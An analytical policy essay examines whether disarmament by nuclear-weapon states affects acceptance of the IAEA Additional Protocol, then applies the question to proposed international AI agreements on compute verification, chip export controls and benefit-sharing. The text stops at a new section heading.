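The events of 2009 and 2010 count against the idea that encouraging words and a small treaty are enough to get states to accept new nonproliferation obligations. They provide very little evidence about what would happen after a large and lasting reduction in nuclear weapons, because there wasn't one.

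### The longer record

Adam Scheinman did much the same job for Obama that Ford had done for Bush. He also considers the evidence for a link thin, even though he favours arms control (Scheinman 2020, *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*). In a longer version of the essay, he calls the historical record "largely inconclusive" (Scheinman 2021, *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*).

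His main example is the 1990s, when the United States and Russia made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. Meanwhile, Iran and North Korea sped up secret nuclear work, A.Q. Khan's network sold its designs, and India and Pakistan tested weapons. But states also extended the NPT indefinitely, approved the Additional Protocol and tightened export controls. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

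Neither group establishes what caused what, though the second could be cited as evidence that disarmament helps and the first as grounds for doubt. The end of the Cold War made cuts possible and also changed the security of nearly every country on the list. The discovery of Iraq's programme contributed at least as much to the Protocol as the cuts did.

Scheinman finds that review conferences tend to succeed when arms control is going well and fail when it is going badly. This fits Knopf's institutional family, but agreeing to a conference document is a much smaller concession than opening workshops to inspectors. Scheinman sees no direct evidence that the state of arms control affects whether states seek nuclear weapons or support repairs to the nonproliferation system.

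He thinks it is easier to trace harm from slow disarmament than benefit from progress, since governments openly cite disarmament when they block proposals such as making the Protocol a legal standard. But this assumes that governments are giving their real reasons. If Brazil refuses the Protocol and complains about disarmament, that doesn't show it would accept the Protocol if it no longer had that complaint.

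### Kroenig's study of the American arsenal

Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had already found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies affect the spread of weapons. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, then tested one version of the claim statistically. He used the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and looked for a relationship with:

- whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons
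- whether states gave sensitive nuclear assistance to non-nuclear-weapon states
- how states voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council

He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them. The result held when he used different measures and when he analyzed parts of the data separately. He argues that other security, economic and political factors explain these decisions, and that American nuclear posture explains little.

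This is evidence against the crude claim that a smaller American arsenal makes other countries less likely to want the bomb. Senator Jon Kyl and Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, had dismissed that claim as a "fashionable notion". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is there a link between the nuclear postures of the nuclear weapons states and nonproliferation?*, they also scoffed at the claim that large arsenals make it harder to rally other countries against North Korea and Iran.

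Security Council votes are the only outcome Kroenig studies that bears much on the second claim. They cover few countries at a time, because the council has fifteen members and five of them are the nuclear-weapon states, which hold permanent seats. His outcomes do not include whether a state accepted an Additional Protocol.

The measure of disarmament also fits poorly with what the withholding states say they want, since smaller arsenals did not satisfy Brazil. A count of American warheads would leave out the test ban, changes in policy on using nuclear weapons, and anything the other four nuclear-weapon states did.

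A dataset of this kind may contain thousands of observations, one for each country in each year, but every country faces the same American arsenal in a given year, so the arsenal's size can take at most 67 different values from 1945 to 2011. Those values aren't independent, since the arsenal mostly grew until the late 1960s and shrank afterwards. Anything else that changed over the same decades, such as the Cold War, the spread of nuclear technology or the NPT itself, could hide a real effect or create a false one.

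Causation could also run in the opposite direction. A president who expects more countries to acquire nuclear weapons may keep a larger arsenal, as Scheinman notes in describing how the nuclear powers hedge against an uncertain future.

*Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (*Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 2017) accepts that leaders are unlikely to check the size of the American arsenal before making decisions, but it also criticizes Kroenig, for leaving out where the United States stations its troops. States may fear American conventional forces more than American warheads. If so, some might want nuclear weapons no matter how far the United States disarmed.

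### Who has accepted the Protocol

Most states have accepted the Protocol, which would be surprising if slow disarmament put many of them off. By the IAEA's count, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Another six, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, had a Protocol alongside a different kind of safeguards agreement. The remaining 47 states with a safeguards agreement of some kind had no Protocol.

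By June 2026 the figure of 138 had risen to 140, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). Guinea and Somalia account for the increase. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists both among the four states that had no comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024, so they were not among the 47, and on these figures none of the 47 joined the total in a year.

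Most of the 47 have little for inspectors to look at. These are some that have more:

| State | Nuclear activity | Position on the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Two power plants, enrichment, a planned nuclear submarine | Not accepted; has cited disarmament |
| Argentina | Three power reactors, enrichment technology | Not accepted; has kept a joint position with Brazil |
| Egypt | Research reactors, four power reactors under construction | Not accepted; cites Israel |
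| Iran | A power reactor and enrichment | Signed in 2003, never ratified |
| Belarus | Two power reactors | Signed in 2005, not in force |
| Saudi Arabia | Plans for nuclear power, interest in enrichment | None in force; defends the older agreements |

Of these six, only Brazil seems to have made disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states an explicit condition for accepting the Protocol, but its 2025 defence policy omitted that condition. The claim that disarmament would lead the holdouts to accept the Protocol may therefore, strictly speaking, apply only to Brazil.

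Iran's case shows that a holdout can respond to an offer that does not include disarmament. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, in return for relief from sanctions, which the other side could deliver fairly quickly. It began applying the Protocol in January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran responded by ceasing to apply the Protocol in February 2021.

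Disarmament has been going backwards. New START has expired, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how a bipartisan commission recommended options for expanding the US arsenal in 2023. The following year, the Biden administration appeared to prepare for deploying more weapons. States were still joining the Protocol during these years, which suggests that the state of disarmament does not determine whether most of them join.

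States that accepted the Additional Protocol recently, such as Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, have very few nuclear activities to declare, so accepting it places little burden on them. Most states that found the Protocol easy to accept have already done so, and those left tend to have stronger objections. Even if progress on disarmament once influenced many governments, that would be hard to detect now from the few that remain.

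Accepting the Protocol does not guarantee a quick reward either. *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the IAEA had drawn its broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had a Protocol. A government that hopes the Protocol will quickly dispel suspicion about it may have to wait years.

### Critics of the nuclear powers that accepted it

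Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa make up the New Agenda Coalition, and all six say that the nuclear-weapon states have neglected their disarmament promises. Yet only Brazil and Egypt have not accepted the Additional Protocol. It entered into force for New Zealand in 1998, South Africa in 2002, Ireland in 2004 and Mexico in 2011. Indonesia, which often speaks for the Non-Aligned Movement on disarmament, has had one in force since 1999.

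Indonesia, South Africa and Mexico did not wait for disarmament to go well before accepting the Additional Protocol. Indonesia's took effect about two weeks before the US Senate voted down the test-ban treaty, and South Africa's a few months after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Mexico signed its Protocol in 2004, when disarmament was going badly, though a supporter of linkage might point out that the Protocol took effect a month after New START.

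This comparison is the best evidence that frustration over disarmament is not enough to make a state refuse. Governments that shared the same complaint and endorsed the same statements about it made opposite decisions on inspection, so something else must help explain why Brazil and Egypt refused.

Their complaint may still matter. In the earlier model, a state could refuse because of the burden of an obligation and resentment together, when neither would have been enough alone. New Zealand has no enrichment plant to protect, so resentment was its only reason to refuse, and that was not enough. South Africa is harder to explain this way, because it had enriched uranium and even built bombs. It may have valued the Protocol more than Brazil did, as a way to show that its weapons programme was really over.

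Indonesia's handling of the test ban is a rare case of a government stating a condition and then dropping it. In 2009 its foreign minister promised that Indonesia would ratify once the United States had. The next year Indonesia announced that it would ratify without waiting, and it did so in 2012, though the United States still hasn't ratified.

A sceptic would say that Indonesia's condition mattered little, since Indonesia ratified without the condition being met. Knopf's supporters could answer that Obama had shown he was serious, even though the Senate had not acted, and that Knopf had this sort of signal in mind.

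I don't think Indonesia's ratification of the test ban is much evidence about inspection. The test ban is a disarmament measure, so Indonesia was adding to the pressure on Washington by ratifying it.

### American influence as a rival explanation

American influence might explain who accepts the Protocol if disarmament doesn't. In the chapter *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*, Gibbons (2022) examines how Japan, Indonesia and Egypt each decided whether to accept it. In the same book, she argues that the United States built much of the nonproliferation regime by persuading other countries to join its agreements, and that American success depended on how deeply each country was embedded in the American-led order.

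Different countries needed different amounts of persuasion:

- For a country with close ties to Washington, ordinary diplomacy was usually enough.
- A country with looser ties might need attention from senior leaders, rewards, or pressure from several governments together.
- A hostile country might respond only to threats.

American efforts to promote the Protocol worked in Japan and Indonesia but failed in Egypt, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*. These efforts explain Indonesia's decision better than the linkage hypothesis does, since Indonesia accepted a Protocol despite its many complaints about disarmament.

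Egypt's refusal is harder to interpret. Egypt has received large amounts of American military aid since it made peace with Israel in 1979, so Washington had something to threaten or offer. Perhaps Washington did not care enough about the Protocol to risk a quarrel with an important partner, or perhaps Egypt would have refused regardless. Supporters of the theory can credit American influence if a state gives in, and if it refuses, they can say Washington should have pushed harder. Ford's complaint about disarmament could apply here too, unless somebody measures how hard Washington pushed without looking at the result.

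The two explanations are also hard to separate. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, so it is both close to Washington and less likely to demand that Washington give them up quickly. A simple comparison of allies and critics could not show which of these mattered.

Power can also explain why states accept arrangements they think unfair. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American dominance after the Cold War let the United States entrench a regime that was widely considered unjust, and uses the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 as its main case. States that wanted to hold out could previously play the superpowers against each other, but lost this option when the Soviet Union collapsed.

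That option has partly returned. Egypt is buying reactors from Russia without accepting an Additional Protocol, and the United States can't do much about it. If Gibbons is right, the remaining holdouts may be harder to persuade than Indonesia was, even if the United States disarmed.

Argentina could help to separate the two explanations because it has drawn closer to Washington while disarmament has gone into reverse. If it accepted a Protocol during the talks over its nuclear agreement with the United States, that would support Gibbons's explanation, American influence, since the nuclear-weapon states had made no progress on disarmament that could account for the decision. If it still refused, that explanation would look weaker, though Argentina's partnership with Brazil could plausibly account for the refusal.

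### Why so few cases settle so little

Researchers can't compare holdouts that have seen real disarmament with holdouts that haven't, because all of them face the same arsenals. Only a few have both significant nuclear activities and a stated complaint about disarmament, and Brazil and Argentina have tended to decide together, so they hardly count as two separate cases.

Some invented figures show how little one can learn from 2009 and 2010. Suppose that someone began by thinking it equally likely that disarmament does or does not move holdouts. If it does, a package as modest as Obama's might have moved at least one of them with a probability of 10%. If it doesn't, one might have moved anyway, for other reasons, with a probability of 3%. None moved. The chance that disarmament matters should then fall from 50% to:

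0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 48%

That is a very small change. Suppose instead that the five had halved their arsenals and brought the test ban into force, and that, if disarmament matters, these steps would have had a 60% chance of moving at least one holdout. If none had moved, the 50% should fall to about 29%. We would learn much only from a large step, and the nuclear-weapon states have not taken one since the holdouts stated their conditions.

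The holdouts could make a smaller step more informative by saying beforehand what they would do in return. Brazil could, for example, promise to open talks on a Protocol once the Senate ratifies the test ban. Brazil would give up very little if the Senate never acted, but if it did, Brazil would have to keep its promise or give another reason for refusing.

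## What AI agreements would ask of, and offer to, states without frontier AI

When Brazil and Egypt complain that others have not kept their promises, they can cite a treaty article or a conference resolution. A government with a similar complaint about AI would have much less to cite, because there seems to be no binding international agreement under which countries accept limits on AI in return for a share of its benefits. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, and governments have made voluntary promises. The United States also attaches conditions to exports of AI chips, but the buyers' governments never agreed to them.

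Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. A few companies in a few countries build them, and most other governments have had little part in writing the rules. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

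### What compute verification would require

Training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Chips and data centres are easier to count than software, so many proposals rely on compute verification, which means checking compliance with an agreement by tracking where advanced AI chips are and what people use them for.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes most of the obligations this might involve. The burdens in the last column are rough guesses for a country with some large data centres but no frontier developer.

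| Obligation | How it would work | Likely burden |
|---|---|---|
| Report large data centres | Operators tell their government about large sites and very large computing jobs, and governments share some of the totals | Low where there are few such sites, though officials must be able to check the reports |
| Register advanced chips | Each chip has its own ID, and companies log every transfer from the factory onwards | Mostly on the companies, but an importer may have to explain missing chips |
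| Admit inspectors | Auditors check randomly chosen chips for tampering or diversion | Intrusive, and could expose commercial or government secrets |
| Forgo large training runs | Developers need approval before they start a run above a set size | Almost none today, but it limits future ambitions |

Belfield treats training runs of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more as deserving extra scrutiny. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for an Nvidia H100, a cluster of 30,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 96 days, while a cluster of 750 would need more than ten years. Most governments would be giving up something that nobody in their country can do anyway, much as New Zealand had no enrichment plant to open to inspectors.

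The promise could become more restrictive later. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss systems that are just as dangerous. Stauffacher, who favours a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations combined with a test of what the system can do, wants a UN scientific panel to review it regularly. If the panel lowered the number, the rule would cover smaller clusters in more countries. A government would be agreeing to a limit that others could tighten, which is much the same worry Brazil had about the IAEA's state-level concept.

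Some checks could be fairly unintrusive. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. A similar puzzle can help locate a chip, because the solution takes longer to arrive if someone has moved the chip far away.

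On-site inspections raise a separate problem because they could expose trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He would have inspectors visit only the largest computing clusters, and only to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The problem is probably manageable, since Brazil and the IAEA reached a similar compromise over the centrifuges at Resende.

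### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models his proposal on the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, much as the IAEA combines inspection with technical help. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

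To qualify, a state would have to align its domestic rules on frontier AI with the agency's standards, track its advanced chips, and let the agency verify both. It could then import as many chips as it could afford.

A state that refused could still buy ordinary chips, but it could not build a large AI cluster. Belfield estimates that controlled chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Stockpiling them beforehand would not help for long, since each generation of chips is out of date within a few years. If the state later complied, the members could let it buy controlled chips again.

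Members might also keep some control over chips after selling them. Belfield discusses chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed certificate from another party. He suggests this as a defence against smuggling, but suppliers could presumably use it against a state that left the agreement. Under the NPT, a country that fell out with its supplier would still have a working reactor until it ran short of fuel or parts.

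The agreement would need the active support of very few governments. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, while each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Egypt could turn to Russia for reactors without accepting an Additional Protocol, but a state that refused Belfield's terms would have trouble finding equally good chips elsewhere unless Chinese companies caught up. In 2024, Belfield thought an independent supply chain was years if not decades away.

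Belfield concedes three drawbacks. Controls encourage smuggling and other workarounds. The agreement would, like the NPT, divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those not allowed to, and large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. China could also see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that American controls already deny China advanced chips, whereas his agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

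That reply works for China but not for a country that could already buy the chips freely, because the agreement would put conditions on access that country already had. The agency's duty to share benefits might compensate for this, but Belfield describes that duty in much less detail than the controls.

The scheme also assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computing power. If developers could train dangerous systems on ordinary chips, refusing to sell the most advanced chips would achieve much less. Belfield accepts this, and expects his institutions to take years or decades to build. Withholding chips from non-participants is the last of his four phases, after a chip registry, audits and new security features on the chips.

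### The American licensing rule of November 2026

The United States already imposes some conditions of this kind on its own. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 was meant to give advanced chips and models to destinations willing to accept safety and security measures. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

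The replacement, which took effect on 19 November, requires an export licence for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there may pass them on to China. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

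The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre anywhere in the world needs American permission if it uses them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as roughly the capacity of 750 H100 chips. The requirement can apply to chips installed before the data centre took on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who cannot show who their customers are will also find it harder to buy more chips.

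This rule is very different from Belfield's agreement. It aims to keep computing power from China rather than to make AI safer, it involves no international agency, and it doesn't require a Brazilian company that gets a licence to test its models or limit its training runs. But its practical demands are similar, since buyers must account for chips and disclose who uses them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is close to the first two obligations in the table above.

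The rule is also unequal in a way Brazilian diplomats will recognise. An American company that meets reporting requirements can send chips to its own data centre in Brazil without this licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one. A state that complies is more likely to be allowed to buy chips that it could previously buy without permission.

### Sharing resources, access and money

Benefit-sharing would offer such countries more. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides it into sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the proceeds.

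Resources include chips, training data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool computing power and ration it among users, or subsidise cloud computing, where a customer rents time on someone else's chips. With enough resources, a country could build systems for its own languages, farms and clinics instead of adapting products designed for English speakers.

Sharing the means to build powerful AI seems to carry the greatest security risk, because a recipient could build systems for cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons. Offering cloud computing instead of chips reduces this risk because the provider can cut off a customer, but it also leaves the recipient less independent. Each resource is of little use without the others, so a government that receives chips still needs engineers and reliable electricity.

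Access to finished systems is simpler to provide. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, or governments could subsidise the price. Developers can also release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it.

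Wider access means more chances for misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block an account, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights therefore gives recipients the form of access that is hardest to take away, but it also leaves everyone else least protected from misuse.

A share of the proceeds could mean cash transfers, stock in AI companies or a global development fund. This is probably the safest of the three because it doesn't transfer a dangerous capability, although a government could spend the money on chips. It would do less for a country that wants to develop its own technology, as Brazil does with uranium. There must also be proceeds to share, and Dennis and colleagues noted reports that some leading AI companies were still losing money.

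All three depend on basic infrastructure. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest starting with digital infrastructure and useful applications, which carry little security risk. They also warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones, and that some governments might support sharing for that reason.

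*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford (2025), defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues mostly weigh security risks against each option, whereas Adan and colleagues make security part of the exchange. That is closer to the NPT, and a sceptical government could make the same complaint about it, that the countries with the technology will decide what counts as dangerous.

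### Whether a binding agreement needs to offer access

Stauffacher goes further and claims that a binding regime on extreme AI risks will attract broad support only if it also provides access to AI. He would bind states only on the gravest dangers, such as losing control of an advanced system or using one to make biological weapons, and leave most other AI policy to national governments. In return, countries would get regional computing centres, public funding for open models, and help with adapting such models. He wants access to be "real, funded, and early", because much of the Global South thinks that the nuclear powers never properly delivered the technology promised in Article IV.

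This prediction is reasonable, but he offers little evidence for it, and his favourite precedent is evidence against it. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and left other banks to national regulators. In his account, nobody had to offer countries without such banks anything in return for their consent.

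It is also unclear how much broad support a narrow agreement needs. If only a few countries can train frontier systems, an agreement among them would cover nearly all the danger, and Belfield's chip controls would need only the countries that make the chips. Wider consent matters more if computing power spreads, or if a country tries to attract developers by leaving them unregulated. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven" and would refuse to sell it chips, while Stauffacher would rather have given it a reason to join.

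### What governments have promised and delivered

The official promises are mostly small, vague or both.

| Initiative | Date | Sum | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | None specified | Statement of principles |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | 2024 | $100 million | Pledge |
| UN Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | None specified | Not legally binding |
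| French proposals for the Paris summit | 2024 | €500 million | Recommendations |
| India's AI summit | February 2026 | No binding sum | Voluntary declaration |

The Global Digital Compact is the broadest of these. In it, UN members agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every government. Dennis and colleagues suggested that the Dialogue could host talks on benefit-sharing, and in July 2026 Stauffacher was still recommending that governments use it to negotiate access and obligations together. Poorer countries can use the Dialogue to ask for such a bargain, but it cannot require anyone to offer one.

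The French proposals were more specific. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a world organisation to set binding standards. According to Belfield, these proposals came from a French national commission, so no group of governments had promised any of them. Wider access was a theme of India's summit a year later, but that summit also created no enforceable right to chips, models or money.

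The United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. That is more than the estimated $78 million of computing used to train GPT-4 in the early 2020s, and about half of what Google is thought to have spent on computing for Gemini Ultra. The US export credit agency has also financed poorer countries' purchases of American AI, which helps the American companies too, but it authorised less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023.

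The US government has since become less interested in international commitments on AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States, which is hosting the group's leaders in Miami in December, would press other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The core agenda also leaves out the plans to redistribute wealth that featured at the previous two summits, in Brazil and South Africa, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. In November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

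China offers more in principle. Its 2023 initiative included support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products and services, and its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Dennis and colleagues point out that such offers are also ways for both powers to win customers and diplomatic support.

Open models may be the most useful thing that states without frontier AI have received so far. Chinese developers have released the weights of several leading systems. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. A ministry in a poor country can adapt these models now if it has the engineers and computers.

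However, nobody had to accept inspections or limits in return. Open models are therefore a benefit but a weak bargaining tool, like the unconditional vaccine money in Indonesia's case. A government that wanted to trade access for obligations would have to offer something it could still withhold, such as computing power or newer models.

### What Washington and Beijing might agree

The United States and China could also settle some terms between themselves and then expect others to accept them. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the next round of talks was due in November. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents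 would trigger it, or what information the two sides would share.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a broader remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control.

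The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November. The United States had issued its new chip rule three days before the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures.

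The incident channel seems the most likely part of the talks to produce rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance.

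Even a modest agreement between the United States and China could spread to other countries, because American and Chinese companies supply much of the world's AI and could write reporting or testing requirements into their contracts with foreign customers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules spread in a similar way, from a few governments to buyers who had no vote on them. So far, Washington and Beijing have not announced any AI terms that they want a third country to accept.

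## Whether states would refuse AI verification until benefits arrive

No government has yet refused international AI verification, because nobody has formally asked one to accept it. Any claim about whether states would hold out for benefits is therefore a forecast. The best predictor is probably whether others need what a state can withhold, since refusing otherwise gains it little. Indonesia had leverage when it withheld virus samples because WHO needed them. Egypt has declined to accept an Additional Protocol, but nobody seems to have needed its acceptance enough to offer concessions in return.

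### What each group could withhold

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. All other countries, including Japan and those in Europe, share the remaining 10%. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover about 90% of this computing power even if no other country signed.

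| States | What they could withhold | What refusal would cost a verification scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Entry to very large data centres | Potentially a lot |
| India, Malaysia, Brazil | Entry to growing data centres and, in India and Brazil, access to big markets | Something now, more if they build what they plan |
| Mineral producers such as Chile and Kazakhstan | Materials for the technology industry | Little directly, though manufacturers could suffer |
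| Developing countries voting together | The UN's endorsement | Legitimacy, if the sponsors want it |
| States with little computing power | A signature | Almost nothing, unless a developer moves there |

The Gulf states have the strongest position. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes plans to send 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the region. Even if each chip were only as fast as an older H100, together they could pass Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. A verification scheme that did not cover those chips would have a serious gap. However, only approved American operators may run the data centres that receive chips under this arrangement, so Washington could get much of the information from those companies. The United Arab Emirates could still keep foreign inspectors off its territory.

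*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists India's vast domestic market and wide experience of digital identity and payment systems among the country's main assets. India could bargain with AI companies over access to that market, though it would be withholding customers rather than inspection. Brazil's market is smaller and Malaysia's smaller still, so Malaysia would have to bargain mainly with entry to its data centres.

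Mineral producers would also have to link two different matters. Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025, aims to secure a supply chain "from critical minerals and energy inputs" to AI infrastructure, according to *India Joins Pax Silica* in India's World. Chile and Kazakhstan joined in June 2026. Either could ask for computing power in return for its minerals, but it might lose sales while it waited, and other producers could take its customers.

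States can bargain with their votes only if other governments want those votes. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, during a review of the Global Digital Compact. It has no mandate to meet after that, so governments that want it to continue will need other countries' support by a known date. Egypt won most of its concessions when other governments needed its support by a deadline. But the United States, which controls much of what developing countries want, opposes new AI oversight bodies and would not concede much to save the Dialogue.

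States with little computing power have the weakest bargaining position. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, against more than 4,400 in the United States. This count is a poor measure of AI computing power, since it puts China behind Germany and Britain. Chinese and Japanese firms supply most of Cambodia's AI market. If Cambodia turned inspectors away today, it would barely weaken a verification scheme.

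### What governments have said

A government could set a condition, such as no inspections until computing power arrives. It could also demand fairness without threatening anything, or simply ask for help. These are the main positions from 2025 and 2026, with an older African strategy:

- BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, demanded fairness. At its Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, BRICS (2025) welcomed Indonesia as a member and Malaysia and Nigeria as partners. In a separate AI statement, the BRICS leaders claimed a right for all countries "to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They called for easier access to "critical components" and more open-source development.
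- Brazil demanded fairness too. President Lula said at the summit that AI "must not be a privilege for the few", according to D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.
- The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has done both. In April 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) asked for help with travel to the Global Dialogue. In May the Group of 77 (2026) objected to measures that "restrict technology flows" and demanded a strong voice in setting the rules.
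- India came closest to a condition. Its minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told the Dialogue that, for the Global South to participate meaningfully, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps", as ANI's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* reports.
- The African Union set no condition. Its continental AI strategy, which dates from 2024, calls for data and models suited to African languages and cultures, according to Cai and Guan. This is mostly a plan for its own members.

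Singh may have said "first" because poorer countries are unable to take part yet, even if they are willing, rather than as a threat. A ministry without engineers, for example, cannot check what a data centre reports. In the same speech, he asked governments to choose "consensus over conflict".

The Group of 77 (2026) went a little further at the Dialogue itself. It accepted that transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential, and said that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can carry them out. This resembles the Non-Aligned Movement's demand that nonproliferation and disarmament proceed together. But the Group of 77 did not say its members would reject the principles without that support, and the financing it mentioned was voluntary.

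Its May statement even contains an argument for stricter rules. The bloc said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient" to deal with systemic risks and that countries must develop AI in a "verifiable" manner. It did not say who should verify this, and it insisted on national sovereignty, so it might still oppose foreign inspectors.

The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, set the clearest condition in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It said that talks on AI governance would be legitimate only if the Global South had an equal voice. This condition is about participation, and the South Centre, as a policy organisation, cannot itself refuse an inspection. It also asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", which would let developing countries check whether the benefits had arrived.

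Governments seem to care more about benefits than other participants do. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government can have that priority and still accept inspections, and none of the statements above makes inspection depend on benefits. But the absence of such a condition is weak evidence of what governments would do if asked to accept inspections, because Brazil published its explicit condition for the Additional Protocol more than eleven years after the IAEA's Board approved the model text.

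### Reasons to expect refusal

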